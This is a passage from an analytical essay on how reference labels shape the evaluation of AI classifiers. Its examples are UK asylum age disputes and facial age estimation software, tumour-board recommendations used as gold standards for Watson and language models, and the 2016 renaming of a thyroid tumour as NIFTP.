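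According to the same paragraph, recognition "declares him to be one". UNHCR means that the official reports a status the person already has. This is nearly the opposite of Searle's use of "declaration" for an act that brings about what it describes. Recognition does give the person an official standing he lacked before, but he is still a refugee if an official wrongly refuses him.

Whether someone is a refugee is harder to define than whether he is under 18. The Convention's definition requires a "well-founded" fear of persecution, and two careful officials who agree about the dangers in a person's country might disagree about whether his fear is well-founded. UNHCR has officials find the facts and then apply the definition to them, and the second step looks more like judging need than working out a birth date. Yet UNHCR treats the answer as settled before the official reaches it. Dworkin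 could accept this for nearly every claim. Hart could accept it for clear claims, but he would say that in borderline ones the official has to decide how far "well-founded" extends.

### Estimating age from a photograph

In July 2025 the British government announced that it would test facial age estimation software for these disputes. The software uses machine learning: it is trained on photographs of people whose ages are on record, then estimates a new person's age from one picture. According to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, the minister responsible, Angela Eagle, called it the most cost-effective option and hoped to bring it into the asylum system by 2026.

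The plan has since slipped by a year. The Home Office wrote in *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from May, that the software was not yet in operational use, that testing would last throughout 2026 and that it aimed to introduce the software at the border in 2027. Jha gave the same timetable that November in *Classified Before Heard* (2026). The German company Cognitec is supplying the software under a three-year contract worth £322,000. The contract began on 1 June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*.

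The software is meant for the first decision on arrival, which comes before any assessment like the ones in *Croydon*. Officers who doubt the age of someone without documents must still treat him as a child unless two of them independently judge that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that he is significantly over 18. Otherwise he goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers may assess him more fully. Someone judged to be an adult enters the adult system, where the Home Office may detain him. As Jha notes, he can't appeal and can challenge the decision only by judicial review. The Home Office insists that an officer will always make the decision and that the software's estimate will be one more piece of information.

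The usual measure of such software is its mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and recorded age, regardless of which is higher. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested these programs since 2014, and the lowest error it has measured on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. According to the Home Office's guide, the top systems have an error of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18.

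People are worse than the software at judging age from photographs. Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers* cites research in which people misjudged strangers' ages by about eight years from passport-style pictures. An officer at the border has more information than a picture provides, so this comparison may exaggerate the software's advantage.

A mean absolute error also doesn't show whether a program tends to estimate ages too high or too low. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* (2026) analysed NIST's results for Cognitec's program and found that it classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in photographs from the US border as adults. Across all four of NIST's sets of photographs, it classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. Cognitec responded in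 Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* that every program NIST assessed shows demographic differences, and that its program's bias is low for its level of accuracy.

The journalists also obtained an internal Home Office report that the ministry had refused to release. According to *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, the report dates from April 2025 and covers seven programs and more than 2.5 million images. The best program tended to estimate that 17-year-olds were 18 or over, and its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years.

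Whether an age estimate counts as a misclassification depends on the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports counted a 16-year-old as misclassified if the estimate was over 18, but officers have to ask whether someone is *significantly* over 18, and the Home Office's guide allows for a margin without giving a figure. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that works with refugees, wants officers to treat people as adults only if they appear to be over 25, which was the policy from 2019 to 2021.

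Suppose a program's age estimates are off by 2.5 years on average, and its errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. It would estimate about 44% of people aged seventeen and a half to be over 18, but only about 1% to be over 25. With an average error of 4.6 years, it would estimate about 10% to be over 25. However, with a cut-off of 25, the 2.5-year program would classify only about 6% of 20-year-olds as adults. The program's errors are the same at both cut-offs, and the choice between them depends on how much worse it is to place a child with adults than an adult with children.

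### Where the known ages come from

NIST's test set has about 11 million images from US visas, arrest mugshots, border crossings and immigration offices. The ages attached to them presumably come from birth dates in passports and other official files or, for some mugshots, from what the arrested person told the police. A passport may give the wrong birth date, especially if it comes from a country where many births go unregistered. But a recorded birth date is usually far better evidence of age than a face, so for most of these people the test probably measures something close to accuracy.

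People in disputed cases seldom have such records, which is largely why their ages are disputed. Lord Hope remarked in *Croydon* that reliable documents are almost always lacking. A developer therefore has two obvious ways to test the software, and neither measures its accuracy on the people it is meant for.

She could run the software on disputed cases and use the social workers' assessments as the reference standard. The result would measure how often the software agrees with the social workers. It might overstate the software's accuracy, because social workers consider a young person's appearance along with his story, and the software may well rate as old the same faces that look old to them.

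The same problem affects the Home Office's plan for officers to test their judgement against the estimate. Suppose an officer and the software each mistake 20% of 16-year-olds for adults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4% of 16-year-olds, and the second opinion is valuable. If they tend to misjudge the same faces, both could be wrong about as many as 20%, and the software's agreement would make the officer surer of those mistakes.

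The developer could instead test the software on people of known age, as NIST does. But these people differ from the ones in dispute. People photographed for visas, for example, have usually not just crossed the Channel in a small boat. The leaked report noted that trauma and hard travel can make asylum seekers look older and that this seemed to affect the estimates, but the effect could not be tested systematically.

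Even if the journey leaves no mark, the children officers use the software on will also differ from those in the published test. Officers won't use it when they are satisfied that someone is a child, so the children they do use it on will mainly be those who look old for their age. A program might classify 40 out of 100 sixteen-year-olds as adults. If officers accept 70 of the 100 as children on sight, and 25 of the program's 40 mistakes are among the remaining 30, the error rate is 40% in the published test and 83% among the sixteen-year-olds for whom an officer uses it.

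Some of these labels can turn up later, unlike the missing ones in the bail study. A's birth certificate reached his solicitors soon after Croydon assessed him. A developer could collect disputed cases in which a reliable document later emerged, and test the software on the photographs officers took on arrival. The sample would be small and contain too few people from places that keep poor records, but it would at least consist of people whose ages officials had doubted.

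### Decisions that other officials reversed

Officers already make many mistakes of this kind without the software. Jha reports that the official borders inspector examined a sample of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. The sample included 29 people whom officers had treated as adults and whose ages local authorities later decided. The local authorities found that 22 of the 29 (76%) were children.

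A larger set of cases gives a lower rate. According to Home Office data publicised by the Helen Bamber Foundation, officers judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025, and 949 of them went on to reassessment. Assessors found 326 to be children, which is 17% of everyone the officers judged to be an adult and 34% of those who went on to reassessment. Another 377 cases were still pending, so both shares could rise.

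People who believe they are children have more reason to seek a reassessment, so 34% is probably too high for the whole group. The 17% is calculated as if everyone who was never reassessed were an adult, so it is too low if any of them were children. Neither figure covers children who told officers on arrival that they were adults. Some do this to avoid being separated from friends, according to the Home Office's guide. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* explains that they may approach a local authority later and have their first age assessment there.

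These are also rates of disagreement between officials. Calling a reversed decision an error assumes that the later assessors were right. They usually are more likely to be right, because they have time to interview the young person and gather evidence, while officers at the border often work under pressure. But later assessors seldom have a reliable birth certificate either. Lambeth's second assessment of M was further than its first from the age that the immigration judge accepted.

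### Is a legal age enough?

An official might think it pointless to discuss a young person's real age. If no reliable document ever turns up, the age set by the last court to rule is the only one anyone can use, and it determines where the young person lives and how the Home Office handles his claim.

This is right if "child" in a dataset means "the system treats this person as a child". The final ruling then makes the entry correct, and a developer who wants to forecast demand for foster homes should use it. When age is disputed and there are no documents, court findings may also be the best available evidence of age, though they are few and cover only people who sued.

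But this label doesn't help a judge who has to decide whether A is under 18, just as Holmes's formula didn't help the judges in *Riggs*. M's case is also a problem for the objection. He had two official ages at once, one valid for housing and the other for immigration. Yet the immigration judge and Lambeth's social workers were both trying to work out when he was born, and at least one of them got it wrong.

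The courts also treat age decisions as open to error. In 2021, the Supreme Court upheld the policy on initial decisions in *BF (Eritrea)*. According to Jha, it held that people should deal with the risk of mistakes by challenging individual decisions. If the officers' decision settled how old someone was, people could challenge only the procedure.

The reasons for having the label also concern actual age. Lighthouse Reports notes that children whom officers mistake for adults often have to share bedrooms with adult strangers. A 15-year-old in one of those rooms faces the same dangers even if a court has found him to be 19.

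## Tumour boards: treatment recommendations as the reference standard

Researchers who test software on cancer treatment decisions usually compare its recommendations with a tumour board's, because no document can show whether a patient should have had radiotherapy. If she has it and lives for ten years, she might have lived as long without it. Age assessments differ in that a birth certificate sometimes turns up and shows whether the assessment was right.

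A tumour board is a regular meeting where specialists discuss cancer patients and agree on a recommendation for each one. Surgeons, radiologists, pathologists, and medical and radiation oncologists usually take part. They start from the pathologist's diagnosis, which other pathologists might dispute. They then decide whether to aim for a cure, which treatments to offer and in what order, and whether the patient needs more tests first. The patient can refuse their recommendation.

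British hospitals have had to hold tumour board meetings since 2000, according to *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* (Martin, Ruta and colleagues). The paper cites a finding by the charity Cancer Research UK that the meetings spent two minutes or less on about half of the patients.

The board's recommendation is a convenient label because it is already on file and is often the treatment the patient receives. It also comes from several specialists who can correct one another. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes*, found that software commonly agreed with boards in 70% to 90% of cases. Buhr, Müller and colleagues, in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, call the board's recommendation "the current gold standard", but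 add that a cancer patient may have more than one correct recommendation. If so, a reference standard with one answer per patient will mark some correct answers wrong.

### One model against three references

Between May 2024 and May 2025, doctors at an Italian hospital collected 101 consecutive cases of brain and other nervous-system tumours that had gone to its tumour board. They gave ChatGPT-4, now an old model, a short summary of each case and asked whether it would recommend radiotherapy.

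They compared its yes-or-no answers with the board's decisions and with those of an experienced radiation oncologist, who saw the same summaries but none of the other answers. For the 61 straightforward cases, they also used the guidelines of the European Society for Medical Oncology.

As with the human rights rulings, a program that always gives the commoner answer can score well on simple agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of cases in which two sources agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes", then

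κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the comparison with the guidelines, the published rates are consistent with 60 analysed cases, in 52 of which the guidelines recommended radiotherapy. ChatGPT-4 recommended it in 38 of those 52 and in none of the other 8, so the two agreed in 46 of 60 cases, or 76.7%. The agreement expected by chance is (52 × 38 + 8 × 22) / 60², or 59.8%, so kappa is (0.767 − 0.598) / (1 − 0.598) = 0.42.

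Sensitivity is the share of the reference's "yes" cases that the model also labels "yes", here 38 out of 52. Specificity is the corresponding share for "no" cases, here 8 out of 8. The Italian team calculated both within groups of cases, but not for all 101 cases together.

| Reference | Cases | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 61 straightforward cases | 76.7% | 0.42 | 73.1% | 100% |
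| Board | 26 cases with some evidence but no explicit guideline | 70.8% | 0.42 | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Board | 14 cases with no relevant guideline | 90.9% | 0.82 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Board | All 101 | 76% | 0.61 | – | – |
| Specialist | All 101 | 79% | 0.58 | – | – |

The 90.9% comes from only 11 analysed cases. The kappa of 0.61 against the board looks too high, because when two sources answer "yes" or "no" and agree 76% of the time, kappa can't exceed about 0.55, whatever the mix of answers. ChatGPT-4 was therefore probably closer to the specialist than to the board on both measures.

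ChatGPT-4's overall agreement was almost the same with all three references, but its apparent error depended on the reference. It appeared to undertreat patients when compared with the guidelines, because it failed to recommend radiotherapy in all 14 disagreements. Compared with the board, it appeared to overtreat them, since in 18 of their 24 disagreements it recommended radiotherapy and the board did not.

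The harder cases explain only part of this reversal. The team analysed 35 of them and left out another five. The published rates imply seven such disagreements among the 35, so even if all five omitted cases were also disagreements, at least six of the 18 were straightforward cases. In at least five of those, ChatGPT-4 and the guidelines both recommended radiotherapy while the board advised against it. Scoring against the board instead of the guidelines would turn these answers from correct to mistaken.

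The team thinks the board was adapting the guidelines to individual patients. In one of its examples of overtreatment, ChatGPT-4 recommended radiotherapy for a frail 80-year-old whose doctors had happened to find a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. The board preferred to watch and wait. The board's choice seems sensible, but a board could also depart from guidelines out of habit, and the agreement score would be the same.

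Researchers have also scored guidelines against a board's decisions. A breast cancer study listed in the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* treated those decisions as the truth. Under one method of counting chemotherapy recommendations, a European guideline had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 78%, while an American one had 97% and 12%. The American guideline recommended chemotherapy for 88% of the patients for whom the board had not. We can't tell from these scores whether the guideline recommends far too much chemotherapy or the board gave too little.

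### Watson and the board's second look

An earlier system, IBM's Watson for Oncology, shows how a score can rise when the board changes its answers. Watson sorted a patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", drawing on published guidelines and the expertise of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared Watson for Oncology with a tumour board in Bengaluru, India, which IBM described as a team of 12 to 15 specialists. The board had made recommendations for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. Watson assessed the same cases in 2016, and the board then did a blinded second review of the cases where the two disagreed. The published agreement was 93%.

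Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that agreement was only 73% before the board's second review. In about 170 of the 638 cases, the board's original recommendation was in neither of Watson's two acceptable groups. After the board reconsidered them, about 45 such cases were left.

Somashekhar and colleagues held the second review to allow for treatments and guidelines that weren't available earlier. That is reasonable, because nobody should mark a board's 2014 decision wrong for not recommending a drug that arrived in 2016. But we can't tell from the two totals how much of the 20-point rise came from new treatments. The board may also have changed its mind about some cases where nothing new had become available.

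As Coiera explains, the procedure could only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, because the board never reconsidered the cases on which it already agreed with Watson. Suppose the two agree at first on 73 of 100 cases, the board changes its answer in one in ten of the cases it reconsiders, and every change in a disputed case produces agreement with Watson. If the board reconsiders only the 27 disputed cases, agreement rises to about 76. If it reconsiders all 100, it also loses about seven of the original agreements, and the total falls to about 68.

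The actual rise was much larger than three points, so a small amount of inconsistency can't explain it. New treatments may well explain most of it. To find out, the researchers would have needed the board to reconsider every case and record whether a new treatment led to each change.

Coiera trusts only the 73% figure, and even that counts a match with any treatment on Watson's "for consideration" list. Watson recommended the board's choice in only 46% of cases. A longer list would have raised the score without improving Watson's advice.

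The second look is also a problem for the view that the board's verdict makes the label correct, because the board gave two verdicts on many of these patients. A defender could put a date on the label and say that each verdict was correct when the board gave it. This works well if a new drug became available in between. If only the board's opinion changed, either both treatments were acceptable or at least one verdict was a mistake.

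### A gold standard that knew the software's options

Watson's agreement with boards varied between hospitals, ranging from 23.2% to 95.83% across the 26 studies covered by the review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where hospitals had limited access to the treatments Watson recommended. Watson's advice may have been worse for some of these patients. But a board won't recommend a drug its hospital can't get, so Watson's score falls when it suggests one.

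Martin and colleagues tested Watson on 213 women with early breast cancer at Guy's Cancer Centre in London. Two oncologists and two surgeons first worked in two separate pairs. At the end of the study, all four formed a panel whose consensus became the gold standard. By then they knew which treatments Watson had offered and what the hospital's board had originally decided.

This knowledge may have raised Watson's score. Suppose a panel finds two treatments equally good in 20 out of 100 cases, and Watson lists only one of them. The panel might choose the listed treatment in 10 of those cases if it hasn't seen Watson's list, and in 15 if it has. Agreement would then rise by five percentage points although Watson hasn't changed. The two pairs had a similar advantage, because the researchers scored them against a consensus the pairs had helped to reach.

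The researchers then allowed for differences between American and British practice. For example, Watson did not follow the London doctors' practice of giving carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, before surgery for one type of breast cancer. The researchers couldn't retrain Watson, so they counted such disagreements as agreements. Watson's score rose from 85% to 92% on the broad plan, such as whether to operate, and from 70% to 89% on the specific treatment.

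This adjustment makes sense if the label means "what this hospital would do", since a system trained on London cases could presumably learn to recommend carboplatin. It makes much less sense if the label means "the treatment that would help this patient most", because the same woman doesn't need carboplatin in London and something else in New York unless the two treatments are about equally good or the hospitals differ in what they can provide.

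Researchers at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok reduced the bias towards local practice by showing oncologists Watson's option next to the treatment the patient had received, without telling them which was which. The oncologists could rate both as acceptable. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) also used cases from this hospital. Martin and colleagues report that it found 70% of Watson's options to be identical to local practice or acceptable.

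### Different doctors and the same patient

The two pairs in London provide some evidence of how consistent such decisions are. One pair agreed with the final panel on the specific treatment in 93% of cases and the other in 82%, so the pairs must have chosen different treatments for between 11% and 25% of the women, depending on how much their departures from the panel overlapped. Martin and colleagues warn that handing these choices to pairs of doctors might introduce unacceptable variation. Full boards might be more consistent, because more people could notice an oversight.

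The Italian specialist agreed with the board in 90% of cases, so in about ten of the 101 cases a competent doctor and a competent board gave different answers. The specialist saw only the written summary, and something said at the meeting may have decided some of these cases. ChatGPT-4 gave the same answer in 100 cases when the team repeated the test 30 days later. But a model can repeat a wrong answer, and the team did not ask the board to decide the cases again.

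A few difficult patients may account for much of the disagreement. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts reviewed 88 past cases, though not every expert scored every case. They chose a treatment that Watson did not recommend in 27 of their 223 answers, and seven patients accounted for 59% of those disagreements.

Where a doctor trained may matter too. The expert who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's recommended treatment 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. With only three experts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

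If two boards agree on 85% of their cases, a classifier that copies the first board perfectly will score 100% against that board and 85% against the second, but neither score is its accuracy.

### Boards that change their minds or lose the comparison

In a 2026 study, Buhr and colleagues let a tumour board in Mainz, Germany, reconsider its recommendations for 17 patients with head and neck cancer after seeing those of two small language models, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b. The board made its own decision about each patient before seeing the models' recommendations. The ethics committee allowed it to change a decision only if a model had raised a point the board had overlooked or misjudged.

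In the one case where this happened, Gemma 3 flagged a secondary finding on a scan that nobody had checked, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. The follow-up counts as an error if a developer scores Gemma 3 against the board's first recommendation, but as a correct answer that the board had missed if the developer uses the amended one. The board evidently believed that its first verdict was open to correction.

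One amendment in 17 cases is little evidence of how often a model would help. In 27% of their ratings, board members said Gemma 3's answers contained information that could harm the patient. The model ranked the board's first-choice treatment first for only six of the 17 patients. The study shows only that even a fairly poor model can sometimes catch a board's mistake.

Researchers in Ankara had two oncologists grade a hospital tumour board's treatment plans as well as ChatGPT-4o's. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* (2025) describes 102 complicated cases for which both had written plans. Each oncologist scored every plan from 1 to 5. The first scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases and ChatGPT-4o's higher in 7. The second scored the board's higher in 34 and ChatGPT-4o's higher in 11.

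They therefore gave the two plans equal scores in 59 and 57 cases. If the researchers had used the board's plans as the correct answers, ChatGPT-4o could never have scored higher than the board. They would also have marked its plan wrong whenever it differed from the board's, even if the two were equally good.

The oncologists knew which plan came from the board, and this may have led them to rank it higher. A third oncologist might also have ranked the plans differently.

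### Agreement by type of decision

The largest of these comparisons with a language model comes from Athens. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.0's treatment recommendations with a tumour board's for 599 women with gynaecological cancers. According to the paper, the model's answers date from March 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model the researchers used.

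The model and the board agreed on the cancer's stage, or how advanced it was, in 77% of cases. They disagreed about chemotherapy in only 8.2% of cases and about targeted drugs, which act on particular features of a tumour, in 6.8%. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.56 for targeted and hormonal drugs. Presumably few of the women needed these drugs, so the model and the board would often have agreed on "no" by chance.

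The researchers counted only major differences as disagreement, such as surgery instead of radiotherapy with chemotherapy. Plans that differed only in the drug combination or number of treatment cycles still counted as agreement. This is a reasonable way to allow for several acceptable plans, but the 92% agreement on chemotherapy may include cases where the drugs or number of cycles differed.

Agreement was lower on the stage than on these treatments, although the stage more clearly has a right answer, because doctors determine it by applying a published classification to the findings about a tumour. The model and the board disagreed about the stage most often for cancer of the lining of the womb (32.6% of cases), for which experts had recently revised the classification. If the revised rules give a definite stage, then either the model or the board, or both, misapplied them in each of these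 cases. Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a question has a right answer.

The researchers used the board's decisions as their reference without having outside experts check them, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also say the model couldn't take account of patients' preferences or the hospital's resources. A woman who wants to have children might reasonably refuse an operation the guidelines recommend. If the board knew about her wish but the model had not been given this information, the model's disagreement with the board would show missing information more than bad judgement.

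### What happens to the patients

These studies compare recommendations but don't follow the patients to see who did better. Coiera criticises the Watson study for measuring a step on the way to treatment and not what happened afterwards. The Athens researchers suggest long-term survival studies as a later step.

Comparing recommendations with outcomes would be hard because every patient in the Italian study received the treatment the board had chosen. In the 24 cases where ChatGPT-4 disagreed, nobody can observe how the patient would have done on its advice. The bail studies had the same problem with defendants whom judges kept in jail.

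Some patients refuse a board's advice, but they often differ from those who accept it. Suppose a board recommends chemotherapy for 100 people, and the 20 who refuse are mostly frail. Five years later, 70% of those who accepted are alive, compared with 40% of those who refused. We can't attribute the whole 30-point difference to following the advice. If 45% of those who refused would have survived with chemotherapy, the treatment would have raised their survival rate by only five points.

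A randomised trial assigns similar patients to different treatments by chance, so it can show which treatment works better on average. A tumour board that regularly recommended the worse one would be making a mistake, even if its members agreed. Trials are less informative about unusual patients, and boards see many of them. A single patient's death doesn't show that her treatment was the wrong choice, because even the best treatment can fail.

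The Athens paper credits board meetings with better survival and closer adherence to guidelines over the last two decades. If this is true, it is a good reason to have boards and to trust their advice more than a single doctor's, but not to assume that their advice is right for every patient.

### What the board can settle

The best argument that a board's verdict makes the label correct is that choosing a treatment involves more than predicting its effects. Suppose 80% of patients survive for five years after an operation, but 30% of them have lasting trouble speaking. After radiotherapy, 75% survive and 5% have trouble speaking. A board can be wrong about any of these numbers, but even correct numbers don't determine which treatment is better. Somebody has to weigh the risk to speech against a slightly higher chance of survival.

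This resembles the decision about whether a child is "in need", which the Supreme Court in *Croydon* left largely to social workers. But the board does not have the same role, because the patient is the authority on what she values. If a board assumes that she wants to live as long as possible, and she would much rather keep her voice, it has made a mistake about her. Her preferences are therefore a reason to treat the board's verdict as evidence of the correct answer rather than as correct by definition.

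The board's power is also limited when several treatments are acceptable, because choosing one doesn't make the others bad. If surgery and radiotherapy are equally reasonable for a patient and the board recommends surgery, a classifier that outputs "radiotherapy" has failed to predict the board's choice, but its output isn't bad advice.

The opposite view, that one treatment would do better and the board is trying to identify it, fits many decisions well, including that of the frail patient with a meningioma if radiotherapy would very probably do more harm than good. It is less convincing when the expected results are nearly equal, or when the better choice depends on what the patient wants. In those cases, there may be a fact about how likely each outcome is under each treatment, but no further fact about which treatment is correct.

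A single recommendation therefore contains several labels, and the board has a different kind of authority over each.

| Part of the recommendation | What makes it correct | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stage of the cancer | The findings and the published classification | Evidence, usually strong |
| Whether anyone has overlooked a test result | The patient's records | Evidence, which another reader can correct |
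| The likely benefits and harms of each treatment | What would happen to patients like this one | Evidence, which trials can test |
| How much a side effect matters | The patient's own values | Evidence, and only as good as what the board knows about her |
| Which of several equally suitable treatments the board recommends first | The board's choice | Makes the label correct, but doesn't make the alternatives wrong |
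| What the board officially recommended | The board's decision | Makes the label correct |

A developer needs only the official recommendation to predict a board's workload, but needs a list of acceptable treatments for each case to advise patients. The blinded method from Bangkok is a good way to start making that list, though the doctors who draw it up can still be wrong about which treatments belong on it.

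## A thyroid tumour that stopped being called cancer

A tumour board takes the names of diseases as given when it decides what to recommend for a patient. In 2016 an international panel proposed renaming a common thyroid tumour so that doctors would stop counting it as cancer. The panel estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year. It was redefining a category, as a legislature does when it defines murder, rather than judging a case, as a jury does when it decides whether someone committed murder.

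The most common cancer of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, is papillary carcinoma. It is named for finger-like growths called papillae, but pathologists diagnose it mainly by the unusual nuclei of its cells. One variant has these nuclei but grows in small round follicles instead of papillae, and often sits inside a capsule. If the tumour hasn't broken through the capsule or into a blood vessel, pathologists diagnose cancer from the nuclei alone, and they often disagree about those.

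*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) renamed this non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. A neoplasm is an abnormal growth, which may or may not be dangerous. The new name keeps the references to follicles and nuclei but drops "carcinoma".

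### The patients behind the new name

The panel included 24 pathologists from seven countries, two endocrinologists, a surgeon, a psychiatrist and a thyroid cancer survivor. The pathologists read scanned slides of 268 tumours without knowing what had happened to the patients. They discussed the most disputed cases in weekly teleconferences and kept 109 non-invasive and 101 invasive tumours for the study. They learned the outcomes only when they met in Boston in March 2015.

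All 109 patients with non-invasive tumours were alive with no sign of the disease after 10 to 26 years of follow-up (median 13). Surgeons had removed only one lobe of the thyroid from 67 of them, and none had received radioactive iodine, which doctors often give after surgery for thyroid cancer. The patients with invasive tumours did worse, although most had received radioactive iodine and half had been followed for three and a half years or less. Twelve of the 101 had an adverse event, including five whose cancer spread to distant organs, two of whom died of it.

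A group of 109 is fairly small for measuring a rare event. If 2% of such tumours came back, a group this size would show no recurrences about one time in nine. But Nikiforov and colleagues also found only two recurrences among 352 tumours in earlier publications, and one of the two tumours that recurred had not been completely removed. They estimated that the recurrence rate is likely below 1% in the first 15 years.

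The panel left out patients who had received radioactive iodine, so iodine can't explain the good results. That exclusion may also have removed some patients whose doctors thought their tumours looked dangerous. A more basic limit is that surgeons had removed every tumour, so the study doesn't show what a NIFTP does if it stays in the neck. The panel thought a NIFTP might be a precursor of the invasive form. *Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* cites American guidelines under which surgeons should still remove the affected lobe, because a pathologist has to rule out an invasive tumour.

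### What a vote could settle

Titus (2016) describes how the panel chose the name. Its members voted round after round into the evening on candidates such as "carcinoma in situ" and "follicular adenoma". They agreed at 11:30 the next morning, half an hour before the conference had to end. The psychiatrist's talk on how the word "cancer" affects patients had persuaded many of them to avoid it.

The panel could decide by vote what to call the tumours and which ones the name covered. It decided, for instance, that a NIFTP must have papillae in less than 1% of its growth. How the tumours behave did not depend on the vote. If 30 of the 109 patients had relapsed, they would have been ill even if the panel had still voted for the same name.

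The outcomes did not determine the name either. Nikiforov and colleagues argue that the tumour has a very low risk and "therefore should not be termed cancer", but this assumes that a tumour must carry more risk than that to count as cancer. Doctors still call basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, a cancer, although it almost never spreads to other organs. Thomas Giordano, a pathologist on the panel, told Titus that they were weighing surgery and radioactive iodine for tens of thousands of patients against the rare patient whose tumour turns out to be dangerous. People can agree on how often each happens and still weigh them differently.

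The panel had no official power to impose its definition, which became official when the World Health Organization accepted NIFTP into its classification of tumours. The criteria later became stricter, and pathologists now have to search the whole tumour for papillae if its nuclei look strongly like those of papillary carcinoma. If a definition puts tumours that behave differently under one name, that is a good reason to change it, even though a definition can't be false in the way a diagnosis can.

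### Were the old labels wrong?

After *The New York Times* covered the renaming, patients began asking whether they had ever had cancer. Virginia LiVolsi, another pathologist on the panel, refused to revise a diagnosis from 2012. "In 2012, that was the diagnosis," she told Titus. Yuri Nikiforov, who led the project, said the panel had changed the criteria and was "not fixing an error". His hospital rechecks old cases only on request and adds the result to the original report without amending it.

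They are right if "carcinoma" in the 2012 report meant "meets the 2012 criteria for carcinoma". But patients and surgeons also took the word as a warning that the tumour could spread and kill. The panel wanted a name that "more accurately reflects its behavior", which implies that the old name also conveyed something about behaviour. The report could therefore be a correct classification and still mislead readers about how the tumour would behave.

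The misleading forecast wasn't necessarily careless, since there was less evidence then, but there was some. *The fascinating history of papillary thyroid carcinoma nuclei* describes a 2006 study of 78 follicular variant tumours, 61 of them encapsulated, in which none of the non-invasive encapsulated tumours came back.

The evidence fits a change in the definition of "cancer" better than a discovery about what the old word meant. Michael Moore might say instead that pathologists discovered these tumours had never been cancers, just as chemists discovered that some of what people called gold was not gold. He would be right if "cancer" had always referred to growths with some underlying capacity to spread and NIFTP lacked it. But if a NIFTP can turn into an invasive tumour, it may have that capacity at an early stage.

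Some of the old labels were probably wrong under either definition. The panel members' hospitals had submitted 137 tumours as non-invasive, not counting a duplicate, and the panel rejected 28 of them. Six of the 28 had invaded. Invasion meant the same thing before and after the renaming, so if the panel read the slides correctly, those six tumours had been mislabelled as non-invasive.

Pathologists had earlier moved the boundary in the other direction. According to *Review of Factors Related to the Thyroid Cancer Epidemic*, they had increasingly diagnosed the follicular variant of papillary carcinoma instead of follicular adenoma, which is benign. One generation of pathologists might therefore have called a tumour benign, the next might have called an identical one cancer, and the panel would call it a NIFTP.

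### A classifier trained before 2016

Suppose a developer trains a classifier in 2015 to label thyroid tumours "cancer" or "not cancer", and tests it on 1,000 tumours. By the 2015 criteria, 500 are cancers, including 60 of the non-invasive tumours that the panel is about to rename. The classifier gives the official label for 950 tumours, including all 60 non-invasive ones, so it scores 95%.

In 2017 another developer tests the same program on the same tumours, using the new criteria. The 60 now count as "not cancer", but the program still labels them cancer, so its score falls to 89%. A program that differed only in labelling those 60 "not cancer" would have scored 89% in 2015 and 95% in 2017.

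The scores can't show why the rival's labels agreed with those of 2017. If its developer had trained it on which patients relapsed, it might have picked up a real difference in tumour behaviour before the panel did. If it had simply failed to recognise the nuclei, it was wrong by the 2015 criteria and matched the 2017 labels by chance.

A developer might try to update an old dataset by relabelling every non-invasive encapsulated tumour "not cancer". Of the 28 tumours that the panel rejected, 14 lacked the required nuclei, so they weren't papillary carcinomas by the old criteria or NIFTPs by the new ones. The other 14 had invaded or had growth patterns suggesting other cancers. If the old dataset resembled the panel's sample, about 10% of the new labels would be wrong. Re-examining the slides may not help, because pathologists used to examine only part of the capsule. LiVolsi told Titus that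 older guidance called for ten sections of a nodule, which could easily miss a single spot of invasion.

Scoring the classifier by patients' outcomes would avoid the changing definitions, but it would measure something else. In the panel's study, 89 of the 101 patients with invasive tumours had no adverse event. If "cancer" meant "causes an adverse event during follow-up", a program that correctly recognised all 101 tumours as invasive carcinomas would be wrong about 89. Many of these 89 patients may have done well because of their treatment.

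### The argument over low-grade prostate cancer

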